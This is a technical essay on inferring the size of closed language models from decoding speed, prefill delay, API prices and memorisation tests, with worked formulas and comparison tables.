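Erdil measured acceptance rates of 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs of Llama models. At a rate of 0.8 with four proposed tokens, each step produces about three tokens. The net speedup is smaller because the draft model also takes time to run. In Erdil's calculations, speculative decoding raises the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second at a similar cost.

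Reported gains vary. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an increase of 1.9 to 3.0 times for its model. In *Speculative Decoding*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested several versions of the technique on widely used serving software and found gains well below the theoretical limit. The number of accepted tokens also differed markedly between requests, datasets and even positions in the same answer.

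With speculative decoding, the relation becomes:

bytes read per step ≈ effective bandwidth × tokens per step ÷ tokens per second

The correction for speculative decoding cancels out if Opus and the reference models all speed up equally. If only Opus used it, and produced two tokens per step, Opus would read 186–210 GB per step and have about 200 billion active parameters at 8 bits. If only the reference models used it, the true effective bandwidth would be half as high and Opus would have about 50 billion. The second case is plausible for V3.1 at least, because DeepSeek trained an extra module to predict a further token, and that module can serve as a draft model.

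The number format adds to this uncertainty. If Opus uses 16 bits and only the reference models use speculative decoding, it has about 25 billion active parameters. If Opus uses 4 bits and is the only one using speculative decoding, it has about 400 billion. Both extremes are unlikely, but speed alone cannot rule them out.

Lower-precision formats raise the speed less than the bandwidth relation implies, because operators can run the model on fewer chips instead. Erdil's economical speed for Llama 3 70B is 83 tokens per second at 16 bits, 99 at 8 bits and 122 at 4 bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 raises the speed by only about 47%, while the number of chips falls from 13 to 4.

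### Time to the first token

The delay before an answer begins offers a partial check. During prefill, the server processes thousands of prompt tokens together, so arithmetic usually limits the speed, and the amount of arithmetic depends on the active parameters:

seconds per prompt token ≈ 2N ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation)

Epoch AI measured this delay in 2026 for prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. Each additional 10,000 tokens added 0.13 seconds for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.22 seconds for Claude Opus 5. If both models run on the same number of similar chips at the same utilisation, Opus 5 has about 1.7 times as many active parameters as Sonnet 5.

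The measurement does not give an absolute size because the number of chips is unknown. Opus 5's delay corresponds to about 46,000 prompt tokens per second. A model with 100 billion active parameters would reach that speed on nine H100s running at half their 8-bit peak, and one with 200 billion would need eighteen. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, the delay rose faster than prompt length, so an estimator would also have to separate the part that grows in proportion to length from the part due to attention, which grows with the square of length.

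*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate version called NightVision. It estimates the model's width from the probabilities the API reports for output tokens, and the number of layers from how the delay grows with prompt length. It then calculates the parameter count from these two estimates. For open models with more than 3 billion parameters, the average error in the parameter count was about 53%.

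That result may not carry over to commercial models. The largest model in the test had 30 billion parameters, and Ellis and colleagues did not try the timing step on mixture-of-experts models in commercial service. Estimating the width also takes a median of about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $2 million at Opus 4.6's standard price of $5 per million input tokens. The timing step needs only 10 million tokens, which would cost about $50.

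### Making a sound measurement

A careful measurement can't remove the uncertainty about batches and chips, but it can avoid several other errors.

- Test the target and the open models on the same host and the same day. Serving software can improve quickly. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, report gains of up to 100-fold in 26 days for one new model.
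- Choose several open models of different sizes, including a dense one and at least one with as many active parameters as the target may have. Find out which number format the host uses for each.
- Use short prompts and fairly long answers. With a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the server has to read 36 GB of stored results per user for each new token in Mistral Large 2, a dense model whose parameters take up 244 GB. With more than about seven such users, it reads more stored results than parameters.
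- Start timing at the first token, so that the result excludes queueing and prefill. Count tokens with the model's own tokenizer, since models divide text differently. Turn off hidden reasoning and use the standard speed setting.
- Repeat the test at different times of day, since batches grow when demand is high, and shuffle the order of the requests. Epoch AI sent its requests one at a time over a single connection and arranged them in shuffled blocks, so that a busy period would not affect only one prompt length.
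- Compare the speed on predictable text, such as a passage the model has to copy, with the speed on unpredictable text. A large difference suggests speculative decoding, because the large model accepts more of the draft when the text is easy to predict.
- Estimate one of the open models from the others before estimating the target. On the Vertex figures, V3.1 predicts 33 billion active parameters for GLM-4.7 at 8 bits, close to the true 32 billion. For Kimi K2 it predicts 23 billion at 8 bits and 46 billion at 4 bits, so even with a known model on the same host, the error can exceed 40% if the format is uncertain.

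## Inferring size from API prices

An API's price gives a rough upper limit on a model's active parameters, because a developer that covers its costs can't charge less than it spends on arithmetic. At $1 per million input tokens, the limit is about 360 billion parameters. The true number is usually much lower because part of the price is profit, and developers seldom disclose how much. DeepSeek's list price for its R1 model was about four times what the company spent processing prompts.

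### From an input price to a maximum size

Input tokens are the better starting point, because arithmetic accounts for most of the cost of prefill. Each token takes about 2N FLOP, where N is the number of active parameters. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. If it rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% utilisation, one dollar buys:

(10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600) ÷ 2 ≈ 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

A million input tokens take 2N × 10⁶ FLOP. At a price of $1 and no profit, N is therefore 7.2 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (2 × 10⁶), or 360 billion. More generally:

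active parameters ≈ 360 billion × price per million input tokens × (1 − margin)

The margin is the share of the price left after serving costs. People often mistakenly use 6N, the training figure, which gives a third of the correct result.

The next table shows the size that a price of $1 allows when one or more of the assumptions change.

| Assumptions | Active parameters (billion) |
|---|---|
| $2 an hour, 16-bit, 40% utilisation, no margin | 360 |
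| Chip at $2.50 an hour | 290 |
| Chip at $1.75 an hour | 410 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 720 |
| Margin of 50% | 180 |
| Margin of 85% | 54 |
| Chip at $1.75 an hour, 8-bit arithmetic, 50% utilisation | 1,030 |

The chip prices are the range that Lee's *Are frontier labs making 80+% gross margins on LLM inference?* gives for long-term H100 rentals in 2025. A single company can also pay different prices. Anthropic told investors that the $5 billion of short-term computing capacity it bought in the third quarter of 2026 cost significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*.

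The last row of the table is closer to a true upper limit than the first, because ruling out a size requires assuming the lowest computing cost the developer could plausibly have had. Newer chips would raise the limit further. The estimator should also use the developer's lowest price, such as a discounted rate for jobs that can wait.

Even then, the limit holds only if the developer isn't selling at a loss. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, reports that the lowest prices in this year's price war are below the cost of serving. In 2024, Anthropic spent $1.94 on servers for each dollar of revenue, a margin of minus 94%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*. At that margin, a price of $1 would correspond to 700 billion active parameters instead of 360 billion.

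Prompt caching is another source of error, because the formula should use the uncached price. If a prompt begins with text that the server has processed recently, the server can reload the stored results and skip most of the arithmetic for that text. Developers usually charge less for cached tokens. According to Analytics Vidhya, DeepSeek charged $0.14 per million cached input tokens for R1 and $0.55 per million uncached ones.

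Comparison sites often publish a blended price instead. Artificial Analysis, which tests and compares models, now weights cached input, other input and output 7:2:1, but around the start of 2025 it weighted input and output 3:1. R1, whose output price is $2.19, has a blended price of $0.43 under the newer weights and $0.96 under the older ones. Putting these two figures into the formula would give sizes that differ by more than a factor of 2, even though both come from the same price list.

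### A test with DeepSeek's costs

DeepSeek has published enough data to test the formula on a model of known size. The Decoder reported that DeepSeek's service for V3 and R1 processed 608 billion input tokens and produced 168 billion output tokens over 24 hours in early 2025, using an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800 chips each. At $2 per chip-hour, the servers cost $87,072 a day. A server handled about 73,700 input tokens per second during prefill or 14,800 output tokens per second during decode.

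These figures are consistent. At the stated speeds, the day's input would keep 95 servers busy and the output 131, for a total of about 227. This also shows that the speeds are per server, although *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), an English translation of DeepSeek's post, ambiguously gives them for "each H800". If they were per chip, the service would have needed only about 28 servers.

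The input speed includes cached tokens, which made up 56.3% of input tokens. Without them, it is about 32,200 tokens per second. At $16 per server per hour, processing a million uncached input tokens cost about $0.14, and producing a million output tokens cost $0.30. R1 has 37 billion active parameters, and the H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, so the formula should return a number near 37 billion.

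| | Uncached input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens | $0.14 | $0.30 |
| R1 price per million tokens | $0.55 | $2.19 |
| Active parameters implied by the cost (billion) | 50 | 108 |
| Active parameters implied by the price (billion) | 198 | 788 |

Given the true cost of input, the formula's estimate is about a third too high, mostly because utilisation was about 30% of the 16-bit peak instead of the assumed 40%. Given the price, the estimate is more than five times too high, mainly because the price includes a margin of about 75%. Leaving out the cached tokens would give a cost of $0.06 and a size of 22 billion parameters, which is below the true size and therefore not an upper limit.

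DeepSeek also calculated that its revenue would have been $562,027 a day if it had charged R1's prices for every token. It gave the profit as 545% of cost, which some reports call a profit margin. The profit would be 85% of revenue. The company's actual revenue was much lower, partly because V3 was cheaper than R1.

### Why output prices are a poorer guide

The formula overestimates the model's size when applied to DeepSeek's output tokens, even with the true cost. Memory limits decoding speed more than arithmetic does, and R1's chips ran at only about 14% of their peak 16-bit throughput. The cost of an output token therefore depends on how many users share a batch, how long their conversations are and how fast the operator wants to generate each answer.

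The cost of serving a model also depends heavily on the chip. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of running R1 at 50 tokens per second per user at $4.38 per million tokens on the H100 and $0.34 on the H200. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and reads it more quickly, though it does arithmetic no faster. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, too little for R1's 671 billion parameters at 8 bits each, so the model has to run across several servers. Serving costs can therefore differ by a factor of 13 with no difference in model size.

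Some developers' output prices add no information beyond their input prices. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, lists prices of $2 for input and $10 for output with Sonnet 5.5, $4 and $20 with Opus 5.5, and $10 and $50 with Fable 5.1. The output price is five times the input price for all three models. The ratio of the underlying costs is unlikely to be the same for models of different sizes, so the factor of five is probably a pricing convention. DeepSeek charged about twice as much for output as for uncached input, although it charged four times as much with R1.

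### Price differences between hosts

Any cloud company can host an open model, so comparing hosts shows how much prices can vary when the size is fixed. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) compared hosts' prices from around the start of 2025, weighting input and output token prices three to one. The most expensive host often charged ten times as much as the cheapest for the same model.

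| Model | Lowest price | Median price | Highest price | Size implied by the lowest price (billion) | Size implied by the highest price (billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | $0.20 | $0.70 | $2.90 | 72 | 1,040 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $0.90 | $3.50 | $9.50 | 320 | 3,420 |

Each size in the table is the price multiplied by 360 billion. The lowest prices give good estimates for both models, though the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B is below the true size. The cheapest host for that model may have used 8-bit arithmetic or cheaper chips, or sold at a loss. MIRI suspects that some hosts accept losses to win customers.

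Hosts still charge different prices for the same model. Artificial Analysis lists prices for DeepSeek V3.1 that vary by a factor of 13.3. MIRI suggests that the reasons include differences in hardware, software and speed, and that some companies stay with a large cloud provider because they already have a contract. A single host can also charge different prices for models of the same size. Amazon charged $2.86 for Llama 3 70B and $0.72 for its successor, Llama 3.1 70B.

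Competition makes the lowest prices more informative than the average. Across nine dense models with an average of about nine hosts each, MIRI found that the lowest price was roughly $0.03 plus $0.02 for every ten billion parameters. By this rule, a price of $1 corresponds to a dense model of about 485 billion parameters, reasonably close to the 360 billion from the arithmetic, even though the two calculations share no data.

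A mixture-of-experts model usually costs as much as a dense model whose size is between its active and total parameter counts. This was true of three of the five that MIRI examined, and the other two cost more than even their total size would predict. The likely reason, based on Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), is that the server has to read nearly all the experts for a large batch, which raises the cost of output and therefore the blended price.

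MIRI concluded that the sizes implied by prices were perhaps closer to models' total parameter counts than to their active counts, but that conclusion depends on how it treated number formats. It excluded an offer of DeepSeek-V3 at $0.25 because the host used 8-bit numbers, although DeepSeek had trained the model partly in 8 bits, so the offer was arguably a normal version of V3. Under MIRI's price rule, $0.25 corresponds to a dense model of 110 billion parameters, which is much closer to V3's 37 billion active parameters than to its total.

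Commercial models have no competing hosts to push the price down to cost. MIRI's rule gives a maximum of 2 trillion parameters for GPT-4o and 2.8 trillion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and MIRI considers both too high. For the original GPT-4, MIRI used Epoch AI's figure of 950 billion parameters for an equivalent dense model. OpenAI's price was 18 times what the cheapest hosts would charge for a model of that size, but only twice what Microsoft's Azure would charge.

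### The 2024 estimate for GPT-4o

The best-known size estimate based on price is for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated that it has about 200 billion total parameters, compared with GPT-4's supposed 1.8 trillion.

OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. GPT-4 Turbo produced at most about 55 tokens per second, and GPT-4o produced 100 to 150. Erdil modelled the cost and speed of running GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it on H200 chips at $3 an hour, and concluded that a model had to be much smaller than GPT-4 to comfortably exceed 100 tokens per second at GPT-4o's price and still earn OpenAI some profit. Erdil warned that the estimate of GPT-4o's size "could easily be off by a factor of 2". The same reasoning gave about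 400 billion parameters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost $15 per million output tokens and ran at around 60 tokens per second.

Combining speed with price gave a far narrower estimate than price alone would have. GPT-4o's input price was $2.50 per million tokens, which allows up to 900 billion active parameters if OpenAI sold tokens at cost.

Later evidence suggests that a factor of 2 was too narrow, though it bears more on the method than on GPT-4o itself. At the end of December 2024, about two weeks after Erdil published the estimate, DeepSeek released V3 with 671 billion total parameters, more than three times the 200 billion estimated for GPT-4o. Erdil later calculated that V3's economical speed on H100s was 116 tokens per second, within GPT-4o's range. R1, which has the same architecture as V3, sold for less than a quarter of GPT-4o's output price. A model with few active parameters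 for its total size could therefore have matched GPT-4o's speed and price with several times more than 200 billion total parameters.

The estimate is also hard to use for training compute, because 200 billion is the total parameter count and compute depends on the parameters used per token. If GPT-4o were GPT-4 scaled down to an eighth of its size, its arithmetic per token would match that of a dense model with about 34 billion parameters. If GPT-4o were itself dense, N would be 200 billion, and training it on the same number of tokens would take about six times as much compute.

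### Anthropic's margins and the Opus price cut

In November 2025, Anthropic replaced Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 and cut the price per million tokens from $15 to $5 for input and from $75 to $25 for output. If nothing else had changed, the new model would have a third as many active parameters. But cheaper hardware or a lower margin could also explain the cut.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that serving customers cost Anthropic $1.02 billion of its $1.16 billion revenue in the first half of 2025, a margin of 12%. In the first half of 2026, it cost $2.38 billion of $16.29 billion, a margin of 85%. At a given API price, a 12% margin implies almost six times as many parameters as an 85% margin.

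These are the right margins for estimating size because they leave out expenses that don't pay for computation on a customer's prompt. Subtracting partner fees and marketing would lower the 2026 figure to 66%. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* shows that counting half of research and development as a cost of serving would lower it to about 55.5%. Either adjustment does make sense for judging the business.

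However, the averages must be applied to a single model with care. If Opus had earned the average margin in both periods, its cost per million input tokens would have fallen from $13.20 to $0.75, a factor of nearly 18. A smaller model is unlikely to account for all of that drop. Anthropic orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and its compute spending did not move with demand within each period. When demand surged, each chip served more paying customers, so the cost per token could fall with no change in the model.

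The case for cheaper hardware rests mainly on timing. At the end of October 2025, weeks before Opus 4.5 came out, Amazon announced that Project Rainier, its network of data centres with custom chips for Anthropic, was running (NDTV Profit, *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*). SemiAnalysis' tests of the H100 and H200 show that new chips can cut costs by far more than a factor of 3, but Anthropic hasn't disclosed which chips serve Opus.

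Anthropic also had a strong commercial reason to accept a lower margin on Opus. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that Anthropic's own Sonnet 4.5 had overtaken Opus 4.1 on the Artificial Analysis index, by 63 to 59, although Opus cost five times as much. The Decoder attributes the price cut to growing price pressure. Anthropic's average margin rose after the cut, which suggests that it did not sacrifice profit overall, but Opus 4.1 may have had an unusually high margin to begin with.

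There is no direct evidence of a smaller model. If Nesov is right that the later Opus 4.8 shares its pretraining with Opus 4.0, Anthropic may not have changed the size.

Market-wide trends suggest that the price cut between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 had several causes. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Over the six months between the two models, that rate comes to a factor of 2.2 to 3.2, so a cut to a third was within the usual range. They attribute a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms and the rest to hardware and competition. If Opus followed that pattern, algorithms would have lowered its price from $15 to about $8.70, and hardware and competition would account for the rest of the cut. The algorithmic part also includes better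 training data and more efficient software, so it doesn't all reflect a smaller model.

The price cut is therefore weak evidence that Opus 4.5 is smaller than Opus 4.1, and it doesn't justify inferring a threefold reduction in size. The new price is also consistent with a wide range of sizes. At $5, the formula gives 1.8 trillion active parameters with no margin and 270 billion with a margin of 85%, or 540 billion at that same margin if Anthropic uses 8-bit arithmetic. The speed-based estimate of about 100 billion for Opus 4.6, which had the same price, would imply a margin of about 94% on uncached input at 16 bits, which is high but possible for one company's premium model.

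Interpreting later price changes also requires checking the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, because a token isn't a fixed amount of text. The investor Tunguz reports that Opus 4.7 used 47% more tokens than Opus 4.6 after Anthropic changed the tokenizer. Customers pay more for the same document even if the price per token stays the same. The formula still works because both the price and the 2N FLOP are per token, but comparing two models' prices per page would be misleading.

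### When price adds to speed

Price is most useful when it is low, because a low price limits how large the model can be. An input price of $0.10 per million tokens allows at most about 36 billion active parameters on the standard assumptions and about 100 billion on the most generous ones in the table above. Speed doesn't provide such a limit, because an operator can make a large model fast by adding chips or serving fewer users at once. Both raise costs, which a developer that charges very little can't afford for long.

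For the same reason, price helps to interpret an unusual speed. The fast mode of Opus 4.6 costs up to six times the standard rate, which suggests that its speed comes from smaller batches, although the speed alone would suggest a much smaller model. A service that is slow but cheap, like DeepSeek's in early 2025, probably runs large batches, so its low speed is poor evidence of a large model.

Input prices also depend on the number of active parameters, the N in 6ND, because prefill costs follow it. Decoding speed, by contrast, may depend largely on total parameters. If the total is known from another source, a low input price can show that the model is a mixture of experts. For example, a trillion-parameter model priced at $0.10 per million input tokens can't be using all its parameters for each token unless the developer is losing money.

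Price ratios between one company's models can mislead about their relative size, even though the models may share hardware and margins. Opus 5.5 costs twice as much as Sonnet 5.5, which is close to the ratio of 1.7 that Epoch AI's prefill measurements suggest for the active parameters of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. But Opus cost five times as much as Sonnet 4.5 before the November 2025 price cut and only 1.7 times as much after it. Estimating size from price would have implied that Opus had shrunk to a third of its size relative to Sonnet, when the price cut may have been a commercial decision.

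## Inferring total parameters from what a model has memorised

A model that recalls many obscure facts needs enough parameters to store them. Recall is therefore evidence of a model's total parameter count, and it doesn't depend on the model's chips, batch sizes or price. In 2026, two researchers used recall to estimate model sizes, one with questions about little-known people and places, the other with passages from famous books. Their methods work fairly well on open models but can give very different estimates for closed ones. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, one gives about 2.2 trillion parameters and the other 122 billion. Even a correct total would leave the training compute uncertain, because compute depends on the active parameters.

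### Why recall depends on size

A model can't use general knowledge to work out the year an obscure college opened, so if it reliably gives such years, it must have stored them. If the year could be any of about 500, storing it takes log₂(500) ≈ 9 bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites experiments that put the capacity of language models at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so storing one founding year takes roughly two to five parameters.

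In principle this sets a minimum size for any model with good recall, however the operator serves it. But the minimum is far too low to be useful, since the 1,400 facts in Li's test would fit in several thousand parameters. Models tend to memorise facts that appear often in their training text, and larger models also retain rarer ones, so practical estimates instead compare a closed model's recall with that of open models of known size.

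The estimate can be too high as well as too low. DeepSeek's V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters but recalls about as much as Li would expect from a model with 1.5 trillion.

Factual recall is a steadier guide to a model's size than reasoning tests, on which small models keep improving. Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a given size, scores on the factual questions rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, too little to distinguish from no change. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, rose by about 2 points a month. An open model from 2024 can therefore still serve as a reference for a closed model from 2026.

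### Li's test of obscure facts

Li, the chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, divided the 1,400 questions into seven tiers of 200. An easy question asks for the capital of Norway, and one of the hardest asks which country contains the mountain Tadekho Hill. Many of the hard questions name a little-known computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. Giving only the correct field earns half a point, which limits the reward for guessing.

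Li sorted the questions into tiers using six models of increasing size, from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question went into a model's tier if that model answered it correctly and the next smaller one did not. The last tier holds questions that all six got wrong. Because the sixth tier contains only questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly, that model's score on it is inflated, so Li gives no headline estimate for the Gemini 3 models.

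A model's overall score is the average of its scores on the seven tiers. Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

score in % ≈ 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(total parameters in billions)

Turning this round gives the size:

total parameters in billions ≈ 10^((score − 24.2) ÷ 15.9)

GPT-4.1 scored 77.2%. Subtracting 24.2 and dividing by 15.9 gives 3.33, and 10^3.33 is about 2,150 billion, which matches Li's figure of 2.2 trillion after rounding. The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the score, doubling with every five percentage points.

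Size explains 91% of the variation in the open models' scores (R² = 0.91). To test the method, Li left out each model in turn, refitted the line to the others and predicted the missing model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48, with 72% of predictions within a factor of 2 and 86% within a factor of 3. The 90% interval extends a factor of 3.2 in each direction.

These figures are probably too optimistic for closed models. Li excluded open models from the fit if frequent refusals or damage from post-training had made their scores unrepresentative, but someone estimating a closed model's size can't always tell whether it has the same problem. Very few open models have a trillion parameters or more, and the largest in the fit, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion. Li's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion, about three times as many, so it relies on the fitted line holding well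 beyond the data.

For mixture-of-experts models, the relevant size is the total parameter count. Among the 41 such models in the fit, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, while active parameters explained 41%. This makes sense because different experts can store different facts, and the test covers many facts.

### The dispute over scoring

The first version of Li's paper, from April 2026, gave much larger estimates, including 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. The 5.3 trillion figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which the speed-based estimate used for comparison, also came from that version. Its scoring deducted a point for each wrong answer. Small models guess often, so many of their scores on the hard tiers should have been negative. Li's code raised these scores to zero, although the paper stated that it did not.

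Benjamin and Lawrence (2026), in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, reran the analysis and found that this choice raised the average score of models under 1 billion parameters from about −0.39 to 0.05, but the score of models above 500 billion only from 0.51 to 0.57. This flattened the fitted line, so the same lead over the open models implied a much larger size. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, most of them about researchers who share a name with someone else.

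After removing the floor at zero and the flawed questions, they got an estimate of about 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They take this as evidence that the method is sensitive to such choices and warn against treating the estimate as GPT-5.5's true size. Li responded with alternative calculations, whose estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion, and conceded that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models".

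Li's July 2026 revision dropped the penalty for wrong answers, so scores can't be negative and the floor no longer has any effect. It also removed 89 flawed questions. The revised estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

The revision is an improvement, but the estimates still depend on the scoring rule. With a one-point penalty and no floor, the revised data give an estimate of 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. That rule fits the open models less well, with an R² of 0.83, which is a reason to prefer Li's current rule. Still, the factor of 3.2 measures only the scatter around one fitted line, not the uncertainty about which scoring rule to use.

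### Nikolić's test of famous texts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tests a model's memory of texts that nearly every developer trains on, not its memory of obscure facts. The 37 texts include *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the United States Constitution. The model is given a fragment of 4 to 24 words and must supply the next word. For each text and each of six fragment lengths, Nikolić drew 100 random fragments and used five differently worded prompts for each. A fragment counted as correct if any of the five answers was right.

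Some models are simply better at continuing any text. To allow for this, Nikolić also measured accuracy on four recent and little-known works and subtracted it. Keeping both the original and the adjusted accuracies gives 2 × 37 × 6 = 444 numbers per model. A standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, combines them into the single weighted sum that best separates the models. With this sum written as *z*, the fitted relation for 19 dense open models of 8 to 405 billion parameters is:

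parameters in billions ≈ 41.2 × e^(0.62 × z)

The fit has an R² of 0.95. When Nikolić left out each model in turn, all 19 predictions were within a factor of 2. The method assumes that models were trained on the famous texts about equally often. Some evidence supports this, as the same texts are easy or hard for models from different developers. The correlation between two models' rankings of the texts averaged 0.91 across all pairs.

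For closed models, Nikolić relies on a lower bound instead of this point estimate. The bound is either half the point estimate or the size of the largest dense reference model that the closed model beats by a statistically significant margin, whichever is higher. Among the dense models, a model that beat another by such a margin was the larger of the two about nine times in ten. This comparison can't give a bound above 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest reference model.

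By Nikolić's count, the bound held for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models in the test, but it was often far below the true size. It was 11% of the total for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro and 86% for Microsoft's WizardLM-2 8x22B. The 86% is doubtful because Nikolić lists WizardLM-2 at 176 billion parameters, which is just 8 × 22, while Li lists Mixtral 8x22B, a model from the French developer Mistral, at 141 billion. If the two models have the same architecture, as WizardLM-2's name suggests, the bound of 151 billion is higher than the true size. Without WizardLM-2, the bound came closest for DeepSeek V3.1, at 60% of the total.

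### Where the two methods disagree

The next table compares the two methods on the same models. Where Li reports only a score, the estimate comes from Li's formula.

| Model | Li's estimate (billion) | Nikolić's point estimate (billion) | Nikolić's lower bound (billion) | True total (billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 1,300 | 444 | 222 | 744 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 150 | 434 | 405 | 671 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 333 | 118 | 111 | 402 |
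| Llama 4 Scout | 35 | 37 | 35 | 109 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,600 | 866 | 433 | Undisclosed |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49 | 572 | 405 | Undisclosed |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,100 | 163 | 111 | Undisclosed |
| GPT-4.1 | 2,200 | 122 | 111 | Undisclosed |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 500 | 21 | 12 | Undisclosed |

Part of the gap arises because Nikolić fitted the formula to dense models. For open mixture-of-experts models, it usually gives less than half of the total parameter count. Apart from WizardLM-2, the point estimates for these models ranged from 20% to 67% of the true size. If the formula underestimates Opus 4.6 to a similar degree, its 866 billion corresponds to a total of 1.3 to 4.4 trillion, which is consistent with Li's estimate of 1.6 trillion. Li's estimate is for Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on, and falls to 1.3 trillion with it off, as in Nikolić's test.

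The same adjustment can't reconcile the estimates for GPT-4.1. It raises Nikolić's estimate from 122 billion to between 180 and 620 billion, but Li's 90% interval starts at 677 billion. The two methods also rank the models differently. Li estimates that GPT-4.1 is larger than Opus 4.6, while Nikolić estimates that it is about a seventh of Opus 4.6's size.

GPT-4.1's guessing explains some of this gap. When it doesn't answer one of Li's hard questions correctly, it gives a wrong answer instead of refusing in 98–99% of cases, and some of its correct answers are probably lucky guesses. A one-point penalty for wrong answers lowers Li's estimate from 2.2 to 1.2 trillion parameters, which is still about ten times Nikolić's figure.

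The rest of the gap may come from error in Nikolić's estimate. Nikolić notes that the method would underestimate a model's size if its developer had deliberately weakened its recall of famous texts, for instance over copyright. Several OpenAI models get surprisingly low estimates, including 17 billion parameters for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But there is no direct evidence that OpenAI did this, and nobody can tell which method is closer because none of these models has a disclosed size. An estimator who has only these two results for GPT-4.1 should use a range that covers both.

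### Refusals

Under Li's current rule, a refusal scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. A cautious model therefore looks smaller than one that guesses, even if both have stored the same facts. With reasoning off, Li estimates 892 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.3 trillion for 4.6, 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Li attributes the decline to more frequent refusals and doesn't take it as a sign that the models shrank.

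The effect is even larger between two versions of Claude Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, which correspond to 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters. On the fifth tier, Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. Nikolić's results make it likely that Sonnet 4 has still memorised the answers, though the refusals alone don't prove it. None of the five prompts in Nikolić's test invites a refusal, and one instructs the model to give its best guess if unsure. The test puts Sonnet 4 at 572 billion parameters, almost the same as the later Sonnet 4.6.

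Penalising wrong answers raises the estimates for cautious models and lowers them for models that guess. If a wrong answer loses two points, the estimate for Opus 4.7 rises from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion and the one for GPT-4.1 falls to 1.3 trillion. No single penalty suits both kinds of model. A better remedy is to change the questions. Li's questions about researchers end with an instruction to say so if the model doesn't know the person, which encourages refusals. An estimator could ask for a best guess instead, but would have to use the same wording with the open reference models and refit the line.

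### Reasoning and post-training

Turning on reasoning can also change the estimate, although it adds no parameters. Across 30 models that Li tested both ways, reasoning raised the score by 2.3 points on average, enough to increase the estimated size by about 40%. Individual changes ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17.3. The largest gain was for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Its estimated size was 181 billion without reasoning and 2.2 trillion with it.

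The effects of post-training are harder to measure. In the text of the revised paper, Li lists Nvidia's Nemotron-70B as the worst overestimate, at 490 billion parameters, and attributes the error to heavy post-training. That figure seems to be left over from the first version, since the revision's full results give 86 billion, close to the true 70 billion. Nemotron's post-training didn't change between versions, so most of the original error must have come from the scoring.

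Hermes 3 405B is a better example. Nous Research made it by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, yet Li's test estimates its size at only 22 billion parameters. It is also one of Nikolić's 19 reference models, whose estimates were all within a factor of 2 of their true sizes. Hermes 3 evidently still remembers famous texts well, so its low score on Li's questions may reflect how it answers more than how much it can store.

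Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion total parameters, but estimates from this kind of test are far lower. Li's text puts it at 18 billion and suggests refusals as the cause of the underestimate, while the revised results give 35 billion. Nikolić's method, which is less exposed to refusals, gives 37 billion, so refusals are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Scout may also have memorised less than a model of its size could. If a developer trains a model on less text, or filters out pages full of minor facts, tests of this kind will underestimate its size.

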